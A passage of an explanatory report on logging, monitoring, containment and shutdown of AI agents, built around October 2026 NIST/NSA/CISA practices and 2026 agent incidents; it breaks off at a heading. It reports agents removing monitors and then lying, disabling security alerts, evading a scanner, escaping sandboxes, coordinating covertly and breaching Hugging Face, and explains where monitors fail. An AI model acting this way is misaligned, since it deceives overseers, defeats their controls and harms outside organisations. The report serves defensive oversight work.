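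An outside organisation that an agent breaks into is in a harder position than the operator, because it has none of the operator's logs and must detect the agent from its own. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October document leaves these victims exposed.

### Why an agent must not write its own logs

An agent that can edit its logs can remove evidence of a mistake or an attack, even if it doesn't intend to conceal anything. The software-update agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario deleted firewall logs because an insider asked it to clean them up. The agencies also warn that one compromised agent in a group may alter logs while it spreads malicious plans to the others.

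Agents have interfered with monitoring even when nobody told them to. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In the first, Astra removed the monitoring from a user's code because the reference it was working from had none, then denied doing so when the user asked. In the second, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off automatic Slack alerts to OpenAI's security team, citing an earlier instruction not to send the team Slack messages.

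Astra's false answer is a good reason not to treat an agent's account of its own work as a log. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* includes a suggestion that agents, or the software that coordinates them, save their outputs to a text file at each stage of a task. The file may help developers, but if the agent writes it, investigators can't assume it is complete or true.

The policy engine, the host and the network gateway, rather than the agent, should write the log entries and immediately send them to a store that runs under a separate account. Their credentials should let them add entries but not change or delete any. The agent should have no credential for the store.

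The last line of the sample entry helps to reveal tampering. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from some data, and it changes if the data changes. The fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. Anyone who alters step 17 must recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry to hide the change. An attacker in full control of the store could do that, so the operator should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to another system.

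An agent or a fault can also stop the logs, so each logging component should send a regular signal, and the operator should treat a missing signal as an alert. The October document recommends shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

### Ways to judge the activity

Operators can choose among several methods of finding harmful actions in the logs.

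| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Known warning signs | Harm that nobody foresaw | Staff time to update the rules |
| Behavioural baseline | Sudden changes in volume, timing or destination | Slow changes, and harm that resembles normal work | False alarms when the work changes |
| Second model reading actions | Actions and sequences that don't fit the task | Harm that looks plausible or left no record | Computing, which grows with the length of the session |
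| Second model reading written reasoning | Stated plans, sometimes before the agent acts | Plans the agent doesn't write down | Computing, and access to the reasoning |
| Decoys | Agents and intruders outside their bounds | Harm through resources the agent may use | Upkeep, which is small |

**Fixed monitoring rules** can apply to many actions together, unlike a policy engine that checks each call separately. One might raise an alert when an agent receives five refusals in ten minutes, or when its token appears at a new network address. Such rules take little compute, and an auditor can read them. They would probably have caught the hijacked summary in Parkinson and colleagues' example, where the agent requested one private repository after another. An attacker who works slowly enough to stay below the limit would not trigger them.

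**A behavioural baseline** describes an agent's normal activity, which software compares with what the agent is doing now. Suppose the GitHub assistant reads an average of 40 issues a day, with a standard deviation of 8, and the operator sets the alert at three standard deviations above the average, or 64. A hijacked assistant that reads 200 issues in a day will trigger the alert, but one that reads 60 will not. If the daily counts follow a normal distribution, ordinary work will exceed the limit on about 0.13% of days. An operator with 500 agents and 20 such measures for each makes 10,000 comparisons a day, so it should expect about 13 false alarms a day by chance.

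Baselines work best for agents that repeat the same job. A general assistant's work varies from day to day, and a new model can suddenly change every measure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), compiled for NIST, lists detecting this kind of drift as one of the difficulties. Another weakness, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is that until a confirmed anomaly appears, detection tuned to normal behaviour is ineffective against an attacker using a trusted agent's identity.

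Operators can watch more than the agent's actions. Microsoft suggests looking for unusual outputs, shifts in a classifier's confidence, and sudden increases in user reports.

**Decoys**, or canaries, are resources that no legitimate task uses, such as a false password or an invented customer file. The October document recommends them for detecting agents that have gained more access than intended. Any use of a decoy is suspicious, so false alarms are rare as long as the operator keeps decoys away from backup jobs and search tools that open everything.

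Decoy files are more likely to catch an intruder that opens many files. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files are decoys. An agent that opens 100 files at random has about a 65% chance of opening at least one decoy, while an agent that opens 20 has about an 18% chance. An agent that knows which file it wants may never open a decoy. The GitHub assistant could also post something harmful on issue 745 without opening any decoys.

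### A second model that reads the actions

A language model can judge whether an action makes sense for the task, which is hard to express as a rule or a statistic. Gartner analyst Meghan Hollis recommends a "guardian agent" that combines a model's judgement with fixed checks, according to IT Brew. Claude Code's auto mode has a model judge actions before they happen. A monitor can do the same, or it can review actions shortly afterwards, which avoids delaying the agent but means harm can occur before the review.

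OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company began to judge whole sequences of actions. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one incident, the model took a series of steps to get around a scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI concluded that checking whether each action is allowed was not enough, and that safeguards must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

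OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added what it calls trajectory-level monitoring. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the monitor analyzes where the whole session is heading and can pause the work when it finds signs that the model is evading a safety limit or a user's instruction. OpenAI then restored limited access and gave users more visibility and control. The incident is good evidence that checks on single actions can miss a harmful sequence. It is less certain that the new monitor reliably catches such sequences, because OpenAI is describing its own system.

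Reading whole sequences can take a lot of compute. Suppose each action adds 500 tokens to the record and a session has 1,000 actions. A monitor that reads each action once processes 500,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole record after every action, it processes about 250 million. Rereading every 50 actions reduces this to about 5 million, but the agent may take up to 50 actions between checks. The operator could instead have the monitor keep a running summary, though the summary may leave out an important step.

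Running a light check first can also reduce the computing costs of monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen describe Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations. These classifiers once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on every output and a full analysis only on the small share that looked risky. Harmful outputs that the light check misses never reach the full analysis, so if the light check catches 95% of harmful outputs and the full analysis catches 90% of those, the two together catch about 86%.

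### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may catch a harmful plan early or show why the agent took an odd step. In the scanner incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. It also told the user, so the reasoning was not the only warning.

Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down what matters. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reported "a substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card also reported that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

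Forkast reports that a related measure, a model's control over its own written reasoning, rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. Reasoning that a model can shape is weaker evidence of what it is doing, so this increase is bad for monitoring, although Forkast calls it an improvement. Forkast also links Astra's less readable reasoning to a design called recurrent depth, in which more of the computation happens inside the model instead of appearing as text.

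Monitors can fail against capable models under adversarial testing. OpenAI found that monitors reading Astra's reasoning can fail in this way, though most of the evidence comes from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Astra may therefore misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does.

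Gizmodo reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra with additional monitoring of its reasoning, although OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that described such monitoring as valuable but "fragile". An operator can reasonably investigate an agent whose written reasoning looks suspicious, but shouldn't dismiss an alert about the agent's actions because its reasoning looks innocent. Operators that rent a model may receive only a summary of its reasoning, or none.

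### A thousand alerts for ten harmful actions

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an operator's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- total: about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about 10 are real

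So only about 1% of the alerts are real. If a person spends five minutes on each, reviewing them takes 84 hours a day, or the work of more than ten people. In general, if b is the fraction of actions that are harmful, c the fraction of those the monitor catches, and f the fraction of harmless actions it wrongly flags:

share of alerts that are real = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

Catching every harmful action would add one real alert every ten days and would not reduce the thousand false alarms. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless actions.

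The example assumes optimistic error rates. With the rates Anthropic reported for Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026 (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses), the monitor would raise about 4,000 false alarms a day and catch eight of the ten harmful actions.

**Ranking by severity** lets people look at the most dangerous actions first. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions send data outside the company, delete something or change who has access, and that eight of the ten harmful actions are among them. With the same error rates, the alerts divide as follows:

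| Type of action | Actions a day | Alerts | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data out, deleting or changing access | 10,000 | 18 | 8 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 992 | 2 |

One person can review 18 alerts in an hour and a half and find most of the harm. A second model could sort the other 992, with a person checking a sample of the alerts it dismisses. In practice, a monitor may well raise false alarms more often for dangerous actions than for routine ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of dangerous actions, the first group grows from 18 to about 108 alerts, which is still manageable.

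Narrower permissions reduce both alerts and harm. Suppose 600,000 of the actions come from agents that only need to read public information, and the operator removes all their other access. The operator still logs their actions but no longer needs to judge each one immediately, so the monitor examines only the other 400,000 and raises about 400 false alarms. If the change also makes five of the ten harmful actions impossible, five real alerts remain.

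The share of alerts that are real rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%, even though harm has fallen by half. A low share of real alerts is therefore weak evidence that the permissions are badly set.

### Who acts on an alert

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can understand it and is allowed to act on it. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, which takes knowledge of banking as well as security. They also cite a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, and say these teams routinely miss critical signals among the false positives.

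An operator could assign responses in advance:

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent uses a decoy password, or its logs stop | Software pauses the agent at once and calls the person on duty |
| High | An agent sends customer records to a new address | Software holds the transfer, and the person on duty decides within minutes |
| Medium | An agent reads three times as many files as usual | The agent's owner investigates the same day |
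| Low | The policy engine refuses one call | Staff review the weekly total |

Software starts the first two responses because people may be too slow. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. A pause also does much less harm than a leak. The person on duty needs a working way to stop the agent and the authority to do so without first finding its owner.

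Each alert should include the log entry, the agent's recent actions and the reason for the flag, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for them. The agent should have no control over the channel that delivers alerts. Such control was the weakness in the GPT-6.1 Sol case. Reviewers should record whether each alert flagged a real problem. Without those records, the operator can't calculate the monitor's false-alarm rate or tell which rules waste reviewers' time.

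### Testing the monitor

Practice 4 of the October document, "Validate and Secure Monitors to Improve Operational Integrity", treats monitors as systems that can fail or be attacked. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should use both people and AI systems to red-team their monitors, meaning attack them deliberately to find weaknesses. National Law Review reports that operators should also assume that the outputs a monitor reads may contain exploits aimed at the monitor. A monitoring model should therefore have no tools beyond the ability to raise an alert or pause an agent, because otherwise a planted instruction that the monitor follows could do more damage than one that the agent follows.

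An operator can estimate how much its monitor misses by staging harmful actions in a sandbox and counting the alerts. If the monitor catches all of 30 staged actions, the 3/n calculation used for clean records shows, with 95% confidence, only that it misses less than about 10% of such actions. Showing that it misses less than 1% requires about 300 staged actions, all caught. Either result applies only to the kinds of action the testers thought to stage. The operator should repeat the test whenever the agent's model, the monitor or the logging software changes.

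### Log volume and privacy

Detailed logs take up a lot of space. An entry like the sample is about one kilobyte, so a million actions a day produce about a gigabyte. If the operator also saves everything the model reads before each action, and that averages 100,000 tokens, the total rises to about 400 gigabytes a day, or 146 terabytes a year. Most of that text is repeated, because each request to the model includes the record so far. The operator can avoid using most of this space by saving only the new text at each step.

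Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to log at a useful level of detail and to monitor high-stakes agents more heavily than, say, one that summarises meetings. They compare this to network monitoring, where engineers may record one packet of data in every 1,000. But sampling is a poor way to find rare harm. An operator who examined one action in 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of seeing any of the ten harmful actions in the earlier example. Sampling works better for measuring trends or for checking actions that a monitor did not flag.

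Privacy is hard to protect because the most useful logs are also the most intrusive. They may contain customers' records, private messages and passwords that an agent happened to read. An agent that works for an employee also creates a detailed record of that employee's day, which a manager could use for purposes unrelated to security. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agent systems gather prompts, company data and keys in one place, which attracts attackers. A central log store can attract them for the same reason.

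Several measures reduce the intrusion. The logging software can remove passwords and keys before it saves an entry. The operator can keep full texts apart from the short entries, as in the sample, and require anyone who opens them to record a reason. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common log format that specifies from the start what companies record, who may read it and how long they keep it.

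Keeping logs for less time protects privacy but can destroy evidence. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that in summer 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it contacted had not noticed. Anthropic could not have done the review without the records of those runs. But a company can't keep every customer's messages indefinitely in case an investigator wants them. One compromise is to keep short entries for a year and full texts for 90 days, and to suspend deletion as soon as an investigation begins. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the demand for evidence with their privacy and retention duties before an incident.

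### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

Rao and colleagues' report, published in March 2026, collects the difficulties that practitioners and researchers describe. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in spring 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds, which ask whether a system:

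- still works as intended;
- provides consistent service;
- is transparent to people and of high quality;
- resists attack and misuse;
- follows the relevant rules;
- benefits people at large.

An operator that covers only security could miss an agent that nobody has hijacked but that has quietly started to do its job badly.

Some barriers affect all six kinds. Organisations share too little information about data, model components and incidents, and they struggle to hire people with the right skills. Other problems are more specific, such as collecting logs from systems that run on many machines and identifying deceptive behaviour. A customer-service agent might use one company's model, another's cloud and a third's payment tool, each with logs that the operator may be unable to see. The operator can ask for contracts that give it access to these logs, which is easier before signing.

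The report leaves some basic questions open, including how often to monitor and how to balance automated checks with human ones. It documents what experts said but does not measure how common or costly each barrier is. The workshops took place before most of the incidents that prompted the October document. Still, the report found that best practices and validated methods are at an early stage, which is a reason to be sceptical of any supplier who offers a complete solution.

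MeriTalk reports that NIST may update SP 800-92, its general guide to managing logs, to cover records of AI systems' activity, the origin of data and models, and evidence for investigators.

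## Stopping an agent and withdrawing its access

Suppose the GitHub assistant has a lease to write code while it fixes a failing build. It has started a sub-agent to run the tests, and an alert shows a test script sending far more data than usual to a file-storage service that the network allowlist permits. The script may be stealing private code or saving large test results. The operator has to limit any damage before knowing which is happening.

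### The steps from alert to restart

| Step | For the GitHub assistant | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrow permissions | The policy engine withdraws write access | Software |
| 2. Pause | The surrounding software stops calling the model and freezes the sandbox | Software |
| 3. Revoke credentials | The issuer cancels the assistant's tokens and any other key it could have read | Software for its own tokens, a person for shared keys |
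| 4. Block network traffic | The gateway refuses everything from the sandbox | Software |
| 5. Stop sub-agents | The software freezes the sub-agent, and staff look for jobs that either agent scheduled | Software, then a person |
| 6. Preserve evidence | The software copies the frozen sandbox and the logs | Software |
| 7. Find the cause | Staff work out why the script sent the data | People |
| 8. Test the controls | Staff check that the repaired controls would have stopped it | People |
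| 9. Resume | A named manager approves the restart | A person |

For a mild alert, the first step may be enough. For a serious one, software can take the first five steps almost at once. It should freeze the sandbox rather than delete it, because deletion destroys evidence of what the script was doing. The tokens need to be revoked immediately, even if copying that evidence has to wait a few minutes.

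A person needs to handle cancelling shared keys because other programs may depend on them. If the assistant could read the key that the company's website uses for payments, cancelling it without replacing it would stop the payments.

### When software should stop an agent by itself

In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets a response to each defined scenario, with the means to enforce it automatically. Responses can be slow when people must make every decision. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour.

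Roth was discussing attackers who use agents to break into other people's networks, and a CISA alert of 30 November 2026 concerns the same threat. Some of the alert's advice also applies to an organisation's own agents, although it is not guidance on controlling them. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA urged organisations to designate who may contain an attack and to make sure that security teams can collect evidence quickly. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, also highlights the call for advance authorisation. An operator likewise needs to authorise people in advance to contain its own agents.

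Automatic stops also have a cost, because most alerts are false. If p is the share of alerts that are real, H the harm that a stop prevents and C the cost of a wrong stop, stopping automatically is worthwhile when:

pH > (1 − p)C

The monitor in the earlier example raised about 1,010 alerts a day, of which 10 were real. Stopping an agent on every alert would be worthwhile only if a correct stop prevented at least 100 times as much harm as a wrong stop caused. Among the 18 alerts about deletions, access changes or sending data out, eight were real, so the ratio would only have to be 1.25. Automatic stops therefore make most sense for dangerous actions and for agents whose work can wait.

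The GitHub assistant's work can usually wait, since pausing it by mistake delays a build by a few minutes. But if a water plant stops an agent that adjusts chemical doses, the water still needs treatment. NHIMG, a site about the identities of software and machines, warns that abruptly cutting off an agent's access can interrupt customers' work or safety functions. The plant's software could instead revoke the agent's permission to change doses, hand control to a conventional controller, and let the agent keep reading the sensors while staff investigate.

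Stopping an agent requires a working fallback. CISA and four allied agencies advise critical infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready in case AI becomes unavailable, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. Their guidance is about running out of paid AI capacity, but a shutdown also leaves operators without the AI they rely on. An attacker might also provoke shutdowns, for example by planting an instruction that leads the agent to open a decoy file. A working fallback makes that attack much less disruptive.

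### What can keep running after one process stops

*Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) covers a workshop NIST held that May, where more than 400 participants discussed difficulties including containment. ExecutiveGov reports that isolating a single machine may not be enough, because an agent can use several tools and connected services. The workshop report identifies "authorization-scoped containment" as needing more attention. Under this approach, the operator cuts off everything the agent is authorised to use, wherever the agent is running.

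An agent may have started copies of itself before it is stopped. A coding agent with a command line and a key for a model service could open a second session on another machine, and stopping the first session would not stop the second. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to map and restrict in advance the ways an agent could do this, especially ways to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or to run a model without monitoring. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. Discarding the machine after each task removes anything the agent left on it.

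Sub-agents can keep running after their parent stops if they run as separate processes with their own tokens. The operator can prevent this by giving every sub-agent the session number of the original task and having the token issuer cancel all tokens for that session together.

Tools may hold their own credentials. If a tool server has stored a GitHub key, cancelling the assistant's token does not affect that key, and a sub-agent that is running could still send requests through the server. The operator has to cancel the stored key at GitHub or shut down the tool server.

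Scheduled jobs are easy to miss because nothing is running when staff look. Suppose the assistant added a nightly workflow to the repository's main branch before the alert. GitHub will run that workflow at 2 a.m. with a token it issues for the job, even if the assistant lost its access the previous afternoon. Staff should review everything the agent created or changed, including workflows, timers, email forwarding rules and new accounts.

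An operator can test in advance whether an agent would keep any access or continue any activity after being told to stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. An agent's reply that it has stopped is not enough to pass. The drill should cover agents that work as a team, since testing them one at a time may not reveal what they can do together. An operator could also try each of the agent's old tokens after the drill and check again the next day for scheduled jobs.

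### How many calls an agent can make after the decision

Revoking an agent's token may not end its access immediately. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, says that an agent typically logs in once and then uses credentials that stay valid for the whole session. He works for Netskope, a security vendor, but the delay he describes results from the way services check many tokens. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires.

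calls after the decision = calls per minute × minutes until access ends

If an agent makes 30 calls a minute with a 60-minute token that nobody can revoke, it can make up to 1,800 more calls after the decision to stop it, or 900 on average if the decision falls at a random point in the token's life. If the service checks with the issuer every minute whether the token has been revoked, the agent can make at most about 30 more calls. A five-minute token without such checks would allow up to 150.

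These figures leave out the time spent deciding. The table shows the maximum number of calls from the moment of the alert.

| Time to decide | 60-minute token that cannot be revoked | Check every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,830 | 60 |
| 60 minutes | 3,600 | 1,830 |

To stop an agent quickly, an operator needs to shorten both the time it takes to decide and the time it then takes for the agent's access to end. An operator that can revoke access quickly but takes an hour to decide is no better off than one that decides in a minute but has to wait for the token to expire. The operator also has to block renewal, because an agent that can exchange an old token for a new one can keep making calls indefinitely.

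Some older systems cannot revoke tokens. NHIMG reports that teams using them block network traffic and disable accounts instead. It adds that organisations with several cloud providers may depend on whichever team controls the relevant one, so the emergency contact list should name someone for each provider.

If every call passes through a policy engine that holds the token, the engine can refuse the next one. This is the benefit of checking every access, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Refusing calls works only if the agent has no other route to the service, and it cannot recall an operation the service has already accepted. A single accepted call may delete a thousand files, so the number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm.

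Someone else may also be using the agent's tokens. Kovalsky describes how attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent, in August 2025 and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. They did not need to break into Drift itself. Pausing the agent would not have stopped them, but revoking its tokens would have.

### The October 2026 Key Practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published the fullest official account of these steps in October 2026. Its ten practices fall into five stages: prepare (practices 1 and 2), detect (3 and 4), respond (5 and 6), recover (7) and report (8 to 10). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's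 most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care. Many of them extend ordinary incident response. The agencies expect the details to change as new techniques emerge.

Parnes, an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises the document for serving the laboratories more than the organisations their agents reach. He objects that it omits the identity layer (the accounts and credentials an agent uses to get into a victim's systems) and that victims may be told late.

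Parnes is right about the main audience. Many of the response steps require control of the agent or its model, and a company whose server an agent has entered controls neither. It can only close its own accounts and connections. But the document does recommend a channel through which victims can report incidents, and it tells developers to notify them. It also refers to federal advice on protecting identity tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Parnes works for a vendor with an interest in the subject, but his criticism still applies when a laboratory chooses not to follow the voluntary practices.

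An operator that rents a model can pause its agent and revoke tokens, but it cannot preserve the model's weights. ExecutiveGov reports that vendors may control both the technical records and the means of repair, and that workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence.

### Evidence, shutdown and the cause

Practice 5 covers evidence. National Law Review lists model weights, intermediate checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), environments, and sandbox and network logs among the things to preserve, as far as the investigation needs them. Developers should also have people verify key facts and have models from a different family cross-check them, because a model from the same family might share the faults that caused the incident.

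Under Practice 6, software should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. Investigators should check whether the paused agents were involved or had the same failure of controls. The operator should revoke every credential the affected agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and remove backdoors and hidden communication channels. The credentials to revoke may include more than the agent's own tokens, so staff need logs of what it read.

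Fixing the immediate fault may leave the cause in place. The practices also call for finding the root cause, according to a Russian news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). If the GitHub assistant's script was stealing code, the operator could remove the storage service from the allowlist, but a planted instruction might name another permitted site next time. If the assistant had uploaded the code on its own initiative to finish the build, filtering planted instructions would not help.

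Because a model's outputs vary, investigators may have to rerun the agent many times from its saved state, in an isolated sandbox, to reproduce what happened. If the harmful action occurs in 5% of runs, they need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Ten runs without the action are therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone.

NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, may not cover all of this. According to MeriTalk, the workshop report warns that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" for AI. NIST plans to update the guide and may add a separate part on misuse and malfunction, but it has set no deadlines.

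### When a monitor fails

A broken monitor may raise no alerts, just as a working one would if the agent were behaving well. According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices recommend that shutdown policies cover this case.

For most agents, the simplest policy is to pause the agent when the monitor stops sending signals. Suppose the monitor sends a signal every ten seconds and the software pauses the agent after 20 seconds without one. An agent that makes 30 calls a minute can then make about ten unmonitored calls. Staff should check those calls in the logs of the policy engine and the services involved before restarting the agent. If the agent switched off the monitor, staff should treat the outage as a possible control incident rather than just restart the monitor.

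In the water plant, losing the monitor should trigger the same handover to a conventional controller as any other serious alert. An operator could instead run a second monitor on separate machines, which would reduce needless handovers but cost more.

### Restarting the agent

Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. According to the National Law Review, the developer should rebuild from verified versions of the weights, software and tool settings, and patch or report any vulnerability the agent exploited. The developer should also confirm that the monitors, logs, network allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work.

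The developer should then check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded tool calls. This is more reliable than asking the model to do the task again, since the model may make different calls. A policy engine with fixed rules will give the same answer each time, but a monitoring model may not, so it needs several trials. Testers should also vary the calls, because a rule that blocks only the original storage address would pass the replay but fail against a different address.

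For incidents during training, the practices call for "training-safe recovery", meaning that the repair should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if developers penalise a model only when its monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid the monitor.

Leadership should allow work to resume only when it is satisfied with the risk. The developer should record the decision, the remaining risk and the lessons in an after-action report. The GitHub assistant could go back to summarising issues with read access only. It should not get write access again until the operator knows why the script sent the data.

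## What the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

The best-documented incidents involving AI agents happened during tests run by the agents' developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published long accounts of agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. For each case, an operator will want to know what access was open to the agent, which limit was missing or failed, who noticed and how quickly, and what changed afterwards.

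Attackers can also cause harm through an agent that does nothing wrong. In August 2025, they used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chat agent. Better model behaviour would not have helped, because the services that accepted the tokens did not stop the attackers from using them, and the tokens gave access to everything they could reach.

In the cases below, the agents took the harmful actions themselves.

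| Case | Open access | Missing or failed limit | Who noticed, and when | When those affected were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July 2026 | An internal store of software packages | Isolation from the internet and from other agents | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July; OpenAI found the link to its agents on 20 July, 9 days after the break-in began | The same day |
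| Three Anthropic test incidents, the earliest in April 2026 | The internet, by mistake | Network isolation, and a defined scope | Anthropic, on 24 July, about three months after the earliest | 3 days after discovery |
| A fourth Anthropic test incident, January 2026 | The internet, by mistake | Network isolation, and a defined scope | Anthropic, in August, about seven months later | By 9 September |
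| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July 2026 | Live websites, on purpose | A rule against submitting forms | Anthropic, on 28 September, 72 days later | 7 October, 9 days after discovery |

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

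The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. They could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to install what they needed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited unknown flaws in the store to get onto the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, and used them to enter the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

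The store also let the agents find each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

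The agents could post on the main message board using only the permissions needed to install packages. A reviewer would probably have approved those permissions. In practice, they let the agents do much more than install packages, because the package store did not isolate its users from one another and could fetch things from outside.

Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. METR found that the agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they got the answers, and they broke into another company, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

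OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's account is more convincing on this point because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, but METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where noted.

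### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- **26 May.** Agents reached the internet through the package store. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
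- **5 July.** After the store crashed, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and closed the routes they had found.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Just after midnight UTC, agents were back on the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant when they repaired the store.

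The June alert, which came two weeks before the break-in began, is the clearest failure because the monitor worked and people connected the alert to the right test. Stopping an evaluation only wastes some computing time and causes a delay, so even a modest chance that the alert was serious would have justified a pause.

The July repair failed for a different reason. OpenAI removed a shared credential and blocked the flaws it knew about, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a service that could connect to the outside. With a new flaw and a new way of leaving messages, they got out again. Before resuming, OpenAI would have needed to test whether agents could get out by any route, including ones they had not used before.

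Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July with an alert that agents had started attacking its own infrastructure. While following up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what the agents had done elsewhere, although Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of OpenAI's package store.

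### What OpenAI changed

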